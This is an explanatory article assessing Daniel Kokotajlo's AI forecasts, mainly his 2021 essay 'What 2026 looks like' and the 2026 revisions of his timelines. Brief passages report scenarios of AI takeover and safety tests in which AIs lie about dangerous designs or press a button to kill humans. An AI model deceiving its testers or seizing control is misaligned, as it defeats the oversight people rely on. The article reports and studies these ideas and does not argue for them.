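# Daniel Kokotajlo's AI forecasting record and the January 2026 revision of his timelines

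## Kokotajlo, his forecasts and the January 2026 revision in brief

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts when artificial intelligence (AI) will match and then pass human ability. He studied philosophy and now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In August 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he posted *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later became his co-author, recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had meant to continue the essay into 2027 and beyond. But he could not speculate freely in public while at OpenAI, Alexander wrote, and the sequel never appeared.

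Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. According to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people do. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, although TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) reported that refusing would cost him about $2 million in equity. He later confirmed that he had kept the equity. That June, he and other current and former AI company staff signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. He then founded the AI Futures Project, where he, Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others wrote *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario for which he is now best known. In it, AI takes over first the coding and then the research at a fictional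 AI company during 2027, and superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, follows around the end of that year.

In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back. Under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner reported that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. On 2 April 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, announced that it now expected the main milestones sooner. On 10 November 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, looked likely in 2027 after all.

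Readers could conclude that events had proved Kokotajlo wrong or that he had been right all along, depending on whether they saw only the January headlines or only the November post. How good is his record, and how should it affect how we read the January revision? Much of the confusion comes from the word "forecast", which here refers to several different numbers.

### The most likely year and the median

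A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads probability over many possible dates. The figures below are invented.

| Year the milestone arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 9% | 61% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 19% | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | 100% |

The modal year, here 2027, is the most likely year for the milestone to arrive. The median date, here late in 2029, is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. These are consistent because someone can consider 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at three to one against the milestone arriving by the end of it.

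The two numbers differ because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but it can easily arrive decades late. Kokotajlo's own beliefs have this shape. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

Suppose a newspaper prints this invented forecaster's modal year in 2025 and the median in 2026. Readers see 2027 become 2029, a delay of two years, although the forecaster has not changed any figures. Now suppose the forecaster learns something new and moves every row of the table one year later. The mode goes from 2027 to 2028 and the median from late 2029 to late 2030, a delay of one year in each. Comparing the old mode with the new median makes the delay look like three years, two of which come from switching measures.

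The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction from January 2026, accuses several newspapers of this kind of mistake. The year in the scenario's title was a mode. Alexander had explained on Astral Codex Ten at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. He said the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because "it would be annoying to change". The journalists had some excuse, since the project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this to the scenario's foreword only in November 2025, seven months after publication. Even with this correction, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

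A forecaster's beliefs are also distinct from the output of the forecaster's model. The AI Futures Project's models are sets of equations with adjustable inputs, such as how fast AI's coding ability is growing. The researchers run a model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and take the median result. They can also run the model once with every input set to its median value, which sometimes gives a substantially different date.

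An all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes after adjusting for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025 the model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the spread on both sides. Reporters that week therefore had several dates they could call "the new forecast" for each milestone and each author.

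### The milestones

AGI is too loose a term to put a date on, and the AI Futures Project has largely replaced it with narrower milestones. The table lists the five most relevant here, from easiest to hardest. The definition of the superhuman coder comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, and the other definitions come from the group's later work.

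| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Do a leading AI company's coding so well that the company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Match the company's best programmer at 30 times the speed, in 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers, on 5% of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Carry out AI research unaided, so that human researchers become unnecessary |
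| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Outdo the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, separates coding from research. An AC need not have much of it, but a SAR has as much as the best human researchers, so the group expects progress to speed up sharply around that point. The test for TED-AI is more concrete. The AI could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI when it plots its past AGI dates on one chart.

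The definitions have changed. In April 2025 the headline milestone was SC; by the end of that year the group was moving to AC, which demands less of the AI. The same beliefs give an earlier date for AC than for SC, so comparing an old SC date with a new AC date understates any delay. Confusing the mode with the median has the opposite effect. SAR also became easier. Kokotajlo and Lifland had required it to work 30 times faster than the best human researcher and in 30 times the numbers, but the December 2025 model dropped both conditions.

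### Stories and probabilities

Kokotajlo's two best-known works are scenario forecasts, detailed stories of the future written as their authors' best guesses. For the 2021 essay, he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote the history of 2023 that would follow, and so on. He and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in much the same way, period by period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and wrote another, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

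The more common kind of forecast takes the form "this event will happen by this date with this probability", as Kokotajlo put it to Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He told her that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims, and he regards scenarios as a complement to probability forecasts, not a replacement. If a story contains 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, about 16 of them should come true, but the chance that all 20 do is roughly 1%.

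Kokotajlo says that writing a scenario makes a forecaster fill in every step, which shows whether the steps are consistent and sometimes raises questions that nobody had asked. For the 2021 essay, he had to decide how chatbots would talk about their own feelings, a subject he says he would not otherwise have thought about. A concrete story also gives critics specific claims to dispute. But readers may take it for science fiction, as Collier did with parts of *AI 2027*, or make the opposite mistake and treat every date in it as a firm prediction.

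Graders can break a scenario into separate claims and check whether each event happened, when, and in what order. They can also measure how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. They cannot test whether the author's confidence was justified, because the claims carry no probabilities. Their results also depend a good deal on which sentences they pick and how strictly they read them. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to show how wrong he had been.

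In the essay, he proposed a different test. He challenged anyone who held its errors against him to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable way to compare two forecasters, but he was unlikely to lose because very few people wrote such scenarios in 2021.

Probability forecasts allow stricter scoring, at least in principle. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A single median date cannot separate a good forecaster from a bad one on this measure, because "50% by the end of 2030" scores 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then. Scoring Kokotajlo's timelines properly would require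 the probabilities he gave to many different dates, and it could not be completed until AGI arrived or a long time passed without it. For now, the dates can be checked in weaker ways, such as by looking at how often he moved them and whether his reasons were good.

The parts of his record that graders can already check are mostly scenario claims, whereas the January revision concerned a probability forecast. Collier asked him how much the essay's success should raise trust in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He said that *AI 2027* looked fewer years ahead but involved more technological transitions to get right.

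### The main documents in order

- August 2021: Kokotajlo posts *What 2026 looks like*.
- 3 April 2025: Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027*.
- April 2025: two supplements accompany the scenario, *AI 2027*'s *Timelines Forecast* on the date of the superhuman coder and Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* on what follows it.
- 31 December 2025: the AI Futures Project releases the AI Futures Model, with new forecasts from Kokotajlo and Lifland.
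- January 2026: the Irish Examiner and other newspapers report a delay.
- January 2026: the AI Futures Project publishes its correction of the press coverage.
- 2 April 2026: the AI Futures Project issues its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.
- August 2026: the group issues a further update.
- 10 November 2026: Lifland and colleagues publish the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
- 27 November 2026: the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel releases *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil.

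## What the 2021 essay predicted and what happened

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on vignettes, short imagined histories of how AI might develop. He wrote each year as if the previous one had come true, which kept the story consistent but meant that any wrong guess about 2024 became a premise for 2025 and 2026. He wrote that he often settled for a development that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better, and that he expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

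The story stops in 2026 partly because Kokotajlo found 2027 so hard to write. In a comment he added under the essay after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he said his unfinished draft of 2027 ended with AI taking over. He wanted this on the record because readers who thought AGI was 20 or more years away had found the published years plausible without noticing where they led. His own median date for AGI when he wrote the essay was about 2029.

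Kokotajlo has described his method somewhat inconsistently. In December 2025 he wrote for the AI Futures Project that the essay "was basically entirely intuition-based", and he gave its success as a reason to trust his gut feeling that full automation of coding was less than five years away. But in the comment under the essay, he described the story as detail added to a framework of trends and models. The essay supports the second description in places. For example, he took his figures for the falling cost of computing from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, then adjusted them. If the predictions relied heavily on trends, the essay's success is weaker evidence for his intuition than he suggested.

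### Chatbots, revenue and hype

When Kokotajlo wrote the essay, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but was poor at conversation. He predicted that by 2022 companies would have models of similar size, trained on better data and on images as well as text, and would fine-tune them (train them further) to be chatbots. He also predicted that people would pay for the chatbots because they were fun, and that intellectuals would dismiss them as shallow. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. He slightly overestimated the pace of progress. When a commenter objected that GPT-3 was not yet obsolete, Kokotajlo argued that it was, but admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use.

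For 2023 he predicted "insane" hype, bitter articles about whether the models had common sense, and a flood of venture capital into apps that mostly did not work yet. He also wrote that revenue would cover the cost of training a model within about a year. Collier pointed out that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, when training a leading model cost more than $100 million. Few people were predicting that in 2021. The prediction covered only training costs, and a company can recoup those but still lose money after paying for salaries and the computers that run its models for users.

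Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that the hype would fade and growth would slow in 2024 because everyone who enjoyed talking to chatbots would already have one. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a claim-by-claim review of the first three years, put this among his worst misses. The mistake follows from his assumption that chatbots would be mainly entertainment until 2026, when they would become useful for chores and cover letters. Users found practical uses much sooner, so the market did not saturate.

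That also helps explain why his forecast of user numbers was too low. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but told Collier that the real figure was already in the billions. More than a billion people now use AI, though "billions" of regular users is a generous estimate.

### The size of models and the cost of training them

The essay's most precise claim is about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kokotajlo predicted that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024 than in 2023, and that the largest run would use about 5×10^25 operations.

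The research group Epoch AI has since estimated the compute used to train the main models of the period. It estimated 5.0×10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023. For models released in 2024, it estimated 3.8×10^25 for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and 3.0×10^25 for xAI's Grok-2. Several of these estimates are rough because Epoch inferred them from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute it knew. The Llama estimate is more reliable because Epoch calculated it from the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the amount of training data.

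Kokotajlo's prediction of a pause in compute growth holds up well, and simple extrapolation would not have produced it. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Starting from Epoch's estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, that rate would have given roughly 10^26 a year later. The first model that Epoch put above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

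Kokotajlo conceded this point in the interview, agreeing when Collier told him that some bigger models had come out of 2024. Epoch's estimates suggest that he conceded too much if we go by release dates. Collier's claim is defensible if we go by training dates, since Grok-3 used about nine times as much compute as Kokotajlo's 2024 ceiling and some of its training may have taken place before the year ended.

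Other details were less accurate. He wrote that the largest training runs of 2023 would last a whole year. Epoch AI projected that leading runs would not reach nine months until around 2027. Compute is the computers' speed multiplied by how long they run, so companies reached his total by running more chips for less time. His parameter counts are also hard to reconcile with each other. The biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and are not substantially bigger in 2024, yet by 2025 they are "trillions of parameters big already".

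For 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that making models bigger was no longer "what's cool". He was right that attention would move elsewhere, but wrong if he meant that training runs would stop growing. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. But Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 operations in total, ten times the essay's 2024 figure, and Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs.

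Kokotajlo probably underestimated how fast costs would fall. He predicted that by 2025 better methods would cut the compute needed to pretrain a giant model to a tenth of its 2020 level, and that each unit of compute would cost a tenth as much. Together these would make training 100 times cheaper over five years, or about 2.5 times cheaper each year. Epoch found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Training and running costs are not directly comparable, but the gap between the two rates is very large.

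### From notes to self to AI agents

The essay's central technical idea is the "bureaucracy", Kokotajlo's term for a system that gets more careful work out of a language model. The model produces each piece of text by something like a snap judgment. A programmer can have it write notes and read them back before going on, or divide a job among several copies of it. In Kokotajlo's example, a shopping component searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and buys a USB stick. A larger system takes the user's request and calls on the shopping component when needed.

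In the story, programmers build the first bureaucracies in 2022, but these are not very useful. In 2024 the notes still work badly because the models get distracted and start writing gibberish. In 2025 the leading idea in the field is to let models run for longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before they answer.

Researchers now call the notes "chain of thought" and the larger arrangements "agent frameworks" or "scaffolding". The shift came a little earlier than in the story. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* credited o1 with establishing inference-time scaling, the use of more computing power while a model answers, as a crucial driver of progress. Kokotajlo's claim about 2025 was therefore right in substance but dated a few months too late, and his pessimism about 2024 was wrong for the last part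 of the year. The essay's term covers both a single model writing a long chain of thought, as o1 did, and teams of models, so he gets credit for either.

Kokotajlo told Collier that at each stage he had asked what people could obviously do next with the technology they had. In his account, models that predict text well can become chatbots, chatbots can write notes to themselves and search the web, and several chatbots can check one another's work. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He could not remember whether anyone was already working on such systems in 2021, so it is unclear how much of this was foresight and how much was close attention to research at the time.

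#### Diplomacy and video games

Kokotajlo was much less accurate about how agents would learn to act. His milestone for 2025 was an AI that played Diplomacy as well as human experts. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another, so a good player needs both language and strategy. In the story, developers put a pretrained language model inside a larger system and train the whole system with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attempts succeed. A million people join a Diplomacy website to play against it. Developers then apply the technique to more and more games, and by 2026 it has produced AI companions that play video games with users and assistants that do real work.

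Meta announced a strong Diplomacy player, Cicero, in November 2022, about three years earlier than the essay predicted. Kokotajlo told Collier that, as he remembered it, Cicero matched human players only when they did not know they were facing an AI, and that Meta feared players who knew would manipulate it into giving up its position. Cicero did play anonymously in the test that Meta's researchers published in *Science*. It played 40 online games and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one. Those games don't show whether it would have done worse against people who knew it was an AI.

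More importantly, Cicero did not lead to general assistants. Kokotajlo noted soon afterwards that Meta's approach was less generalisable than the one he had imagined. He told Collier that developers had instead trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research problems, and that his account of the route had been "totally wrong". But he was right that developers would use reinforcement learning to make pretrained language models pursue goals.

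Kokotajlo now thinks he would have dropped the prediction about video games if he had made a simple estimate of costs and revenue. A model has to process a lot of visual data to follow a game in real time, which is expensive, and OpenAI would earn little extra revenue from a model that could play Minecraft with users.

#### Assistants in 2026

Kokotajlo wrote of 2026 that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned," and both he and Collier counted this prediction as a clear success. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which supports their judgment. In the interview, Kokotajlo described his 2025 prediction as good agents that could browse the internet, run for long periods and chat. That description doesn't quite match the essay, where the 2025 section covers Diplomacy and more agent-like training, and working assistants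 arrive only in 2026.

If anything, AI assistants have gone further than the essay predicted. Its assistants order toothpaste, comment on cover letters and advise on whether to wear shorts. The essay hardly mentions programming, apart from an early "web dev" skill for building personal websites. Yet coding became one of the main things developers trained agents to do, and Kokotajlo's later forecasts depend on it more than on any other ability.

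### Chips, factories and the physical world

Kokotajlo wrote of 2024 that the United States and China were "in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". Astral Codex Ten listed this among the essay's few errors, because the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. Collier also treated it as two years late. Both criticisms assume that "now" means the restrictions began in 2024. That is a natural reading, since his sections on 2022 and 2023 do not mention them, but the sentence accurately describes 2024.

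Kokotajlo's prediction about chip factories was more clearly wrong. In the story, a chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories), and a new shortage begins in 2026 as demand overtakes them. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* counted seven new fabs that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier said that nearly all the planned fabs had run late and that she did not think any were producing in 2024. That last claim is too strong for fabs in general, but it matches the count for the most advanced chips. She also said the shortage had become worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Kokotajlo was right to expect a shortage in 2026 but wrong that the industry would catch up with demand first.

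Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build fabs and how much AI would help design chips. But he disagreed with Collier's more general claim that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He called this a myth and said that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy. Collier objected that she had not been talking about how widely people used AI. He replied that fabs were only one example of the physical world, that he had never predicted humanoid robots everywhere, and that he had also written that self-driving cars would not arrive soon.

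Collier's objection is valid but limited. A chatbot can reach a billion people on phones they already own, so its spread reveals little about how long a factory takes to build. Kokotajlo's point about cars is more relevant, but he underestimated the technology. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2023, the year he wrote that self-driving cars did not seem to be "happening anytime soon". He was too optimistic about the physical world in one case and too pessimistic in another, so the essay cannot settle their argument.

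Kokotajlo also said he had underestimated economic growth. He told Collier he had said that AI would not produce any growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026. He had actually written that the new products had not accelerated *world* GDP growth, just as the internet had not. To show that this was too cautious, he would need evidence that AI was making the world economy grow faster, and he offered none. Spending on data centres adds to a country's GDP, because GDP includes construction and equipment, but that can happen before AI makes anyone else more productive. Full figures for 2026 will not be available until 2027, but for now his original claim seems more likely to be right than his criticism of it.

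### Propaganda and the divided internet

Much of the essay concerns persuasion, the area where Kokotajlo's predictions differed most clearly from what happened. In his account of 2024, Russia and other states use language models to produce propaganda cheaply. Political campaigns train models on polling data to find out which content moves people towards a chosen opinion. Social networks adjust their recommendation algorithms to steer users away from posts that a moderator would want to remove. He also mentions in passing that Kamala Harris is elected president that year, but Donald Trump won the election.

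By 2026 the internet in the story has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay inside one of them and adopt its opinions. For example, Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" set of services with its own email program, social network and payment system.

None of this happened on nearly the scale he described, which Kokotajlo accepted only gradually. In the comments on *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, he joked that the Mormon services had not appeared but that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social, so perhaps things were "basically on track". He then pointed out that many left-wing users were still on Twitter. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "basically missed this", and that he would have claimed success only if the division between X (formerly Twitter) and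 its rival Bluesky had gone further.

He explained that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left in their moderation decisions, and he had assumed they would keep doing so, with better tools, until the right built its own internet. Instead, the practice became unfashionable, and some of the companies moved towards Trump.

Collier and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether the rest of the prediction had failed. The essay had each territory's chatbots settling into different opinions, but Collier argued that AI models had turned out to hold similar political views wherever companies built them. xAI had tried with limited success to make its chatbot Grok less liberal, and a Chinese developer had told her that the official line in Chinese models was a crude layer on top of much the same training data. Kokotajlo answered that a competent propagandist would give a model only a slight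 tilt, which outsiders would struggle to detect in its answers, and that openly partisan chatbots had never been his main concern. They were at least one of his concerns, since he had written that companies would reward chatbots partly for convincing users to hold "better views".

He also said that AI propaganda might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it, because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. That is a good reason to be unsure how much propaganda there is, but it is not evidence for his forecast. If undetectable influence could count in the forecast's favour, no evidence could count against it. The parts that anyone could observe, such as separate email systems for separate ideologies, did not come true. He eventually agreed that he was probably wrong overall, though he still called the matter uncertain.

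### Chatbots on their feelings, and tests of treachery

Kokotajlo is fonder of another social prediction, which he called "chatbot class consciousness" after the Marxist idea that workers come to see their shared position. He wrote that people would ask chatbots millions of times a day what it was like to be a chatbot, and that the chatbots would learn to give whatever answers training rewarded. At first they would contradict themselves, embarrassing their makers and creating pressure for a consistent story. Flat denials of feelings would bore users. The popular answer would be that some things were painful, that the system was rigged, and that the chatbot longed for humans and AIs to live together in harmony.

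People do ask these questions, and companies do train their models in how to answer them. Kokotajlo told Collier he had correctly predicted that chatbots would start by reciting that they were language models without feelings, and that this would not last. He gave himself too much credit for the first prediction, since the chatbots in the essay begin with inconsistent answers, and it mentions denials only as something that some companies attempt. His claim about the second is stronger, since companies have taken different approaches. Anthropic has written a constitution, a long statement of the character it wants its model Claude to have, while OpenAI, in Kokotajlo's description, presents its model more as a tool.

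He expected competition for users to drive this change. Collier doubted it, because she thought that Anthropic and xAI had chosen their models' personalities out of conviction and that people picked a chatbot for other reasons, such as its coding ability. Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. The shared grievance he imagined has not become the usual answer either. The closest example Collier could think of was "spiralism", a quasi-mystical way of talking that spread among some chatbots and their users in mid-2025. Kokotajlo called it a good example but did not claim full credit, since he had not foreseen that users' posts about such conversations would enter the training data and reinforce the behaviour.

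His account of safety testing in 2025 was closer. In the story, researchers try to reveal deception by setting traps in which an AI could gain from treachery. Some AIs lie about how dangerous a proposed design is, or press a button to kill all humans. The press covers the results excitedly, but few people change their minds, because a different set-up produces the opposite behaviour. Collier said that such experiments, and the arguments that followed, had certainly happened a lot in 2025.

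In some set-ups, the AIs in Kokotajlo's story say that Islam is true. He included this as a control, reasoning that a single alarming answer proves little if a tester can talk a model into saying almost anything. He later briefly tried to get ChatGPT to say the same thing and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing.

A smaller prediction about 2025 seems to have been wrong. He wrote that at least one popular post on LessWrong, the forum where he published the essay, would turn out to have been written mostly by an AI. Neither he nor Collier could recall such a case. An AI could have written one unnoticed, but that wouldn't fulfill the prediction, because he said people would find out.

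### Where he was early, late or wrong

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* found that Kokotajlo's technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society. His predictions about propaganda, factories, and the progression from chatbots to reasoning to agents fit that pattern, but there are many exceptions. His predictions about revenue, arguments over whether chatbots understand anything, and the public's muted response to alarming safety tests concerned business or society, and they held up well. He was wrong about several technical matters, including the use of games to train agents and the length of training runs.

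The dates of his claims give a more useful picture.

| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is obsolete | 2022 | Arguably true, but newer models were weaker than he expected |
| Revenue covers training costs within about a year | 2023 | On time |
| Largest training run uses about 5×10^25 operations | 2024 | On time, judging by models released that year |
| Chip export limits are in force | 2024 | In force since 2022 |
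| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Did not happen |
| Chatbot growth slows | 2024 | Did not happen |
| AI plays Diplomacy at expert level | 2025 | 2022, against players who did not know |
| Longer reasoning becomes a main route to progress | 2025 | Late 2024 |
| AI assistants do useful work | 2026 | On time or slightly early |
| Hundreds of millions use chatbots regularly | 2026 | More than a billion people use AI |
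| The internet splits into ideological territories | 2026 | Did not happen |

After 2022, AI abilities that missed the essay's schedule usually arrived early. The predictions that failed mostly required many people outside the AI companies to act, by building factories or moving their whole online lives to a new set of services. Kokotajlo was good at working out what AI developers would try next, but he tended to assume that the rest of society would make the most of whatever they produced.

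That pattern rests on few cases, and they are not independent. The success of long reasoning in 2024 is a large part of why assistants worked by 2026, so those two rows partly measure the same thing. Diplomacy is a doubtful example of an early arrival because Cicero lacked the general method that made the milestone important in the story. Even so, Kokotajlo more often predicted AI abilities too late than too early over these five years, so the essay gives little support to the idea that he habitually expects them too soon.

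## How graders and the press scored the 2021 essay

In early 2025 Jonny Spicer, who worked at Sage, an organisation that builds interactive explainers about AI, scored the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 in a LessWrong post titled *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. When *AI 2027* came out that April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that his earlier predictions had "held up well" and linked those words to Spicer's post.

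### An hour of grading

Spicer listed every statement in the three sections that he could reasonably treat as a meaningful prediction, including ones as loose as "The hype is building". He scored each for correctness and difficulty, on scales that the consultancy Arb Research had used to grade science fiction writers. Correctness was 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty ran from 1 to 5: already generally known (1), expert consensus (2), speculative but on trend (3), above the trend or oddly detailed (4), and prescient, with no trend to go on (5). A claim's "smartness", from 0 to 10, is the product of the two scores.

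He spent about an hour marking the claims, or less than two minutes on each. He relied mostly on intuition and did a quick web search when he was especially unsure. He then showed the marks to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, and changed several of the correctness scores. Lifland had not reviewed every prediction carefully and did not endorse all the scores.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) called this an "independent evaluation", which is too generous. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland co-founded Sage and advises it. Spicer disclosed that he and Lifland had discussed the scores, and there is no sign that he biased them, but scores from a grader with no ties to Kokotajlo's group would be stronger evidence.

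| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The yearly counts are Spicer's, and the bottom row and last column are calculated from them. His own bottom row listed 19 right, 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong claims, which add up to 33, but he printed a total of 35. A reader noticed the error and proposed 37, which is also wrong.

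Spicer reported a mean correctness of 1.43, but his yearly counts give 1.34. The slip in the totals does not explain the gap, since his printed figures would give 1.39. He may have calculated the mean before changing some scores and the table afterward, or the reverse, but that is a guess. Raising three of the 35 claims by one mark each would account for the difference.

Either figure is good for a forecast written as a story. Just over half of the claims were fully right and a fifth were wrong. Spicer thought the essay had foreseen the pace of progress "remarkably accurately" and was, if anything, "under-optimistic on capabilities". The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Spicer had expected accuracy to decline each year, and with only 9 to 16 claims a year, some of the drop could be chance.

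### The comparison with Isaac Asimov

Spicer compared Kokotajlo's averages of 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness with Arb's results for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 and 2.50. Spicer called the comparison "somewhat unfair" because Asimov's predictions were about events 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo's were about events less than three and a half years ahead, and by 2024 his mean correctness was closer to Asimov's than to his own for 2022.

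Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the typical difficulty of the claims that earned marks. The result is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo, between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend", and about 3.0 for Asimov. Kokotajlo therefore scored higher because he was right more often, though on somewhat easier claims. The gap in difficulty means little on its own, because different people graded the two men and it is hard to compare guesses about next year with guesses about the next generation.

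Smartness is an odd measure, because a forecaster who only repeated the expert consensus and was right every time would average 4.0 and beat both of them.

Arb's work was far more thorough than Spicer's. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer estimated that Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, including work by paid crowd workers. Arb's report still did not settle how good the futurists' record was. Arb's client, Holden Karnofsky, concluded that the record seemed fine, whereas the blogger Dan Luu examined past predictions in detail and judged it quite bad, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

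### What journalists and commentators concluded

The best-known praise for Kokotajlo's essay came from Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who wrote that "a number of his predictions proved prescient" but did not say how many or which ones. His column also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). An encyclopedia entry, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, repeats Roose's remark as its only assessment of the essay. Roose did not take the essay as proof that the new scenario was right. He doubted that superhuman coders would automatically acquire the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he was wary of forecasts that assume smooth exponential progress.

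Scott Alexander was much more emphatic. "He got it all right," he wrote on Astral Codex Ten, then qualified this with "Okay, not literally all." He listed as errors the essay's dates for the chip export controls and the Diplomacy result, and its prediction of a surge in AI propaganda, which never came. He added that most of 2025 and 2026 still lay ahead. He left out two predictions that Spicer had ranked among the worst, about new chip factories and slowing chatbot growth. More cautiously, he wrote that a reader who missed the date might take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years.

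Alexander disclosed that he had been volunteering on *AI 2027* since the previous October, which gave him an interest in the matter. He also wrote that the team had no illusions about being "as lucky as last time". He mentioned that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay appeared, as a sign that other people had noticed it. But OpenAI hired him in 2022, when hardly any of the predictions had come due, so the hiring suggests at most that people there found his thinking impressive and is not evidence that his predictions were accurate.

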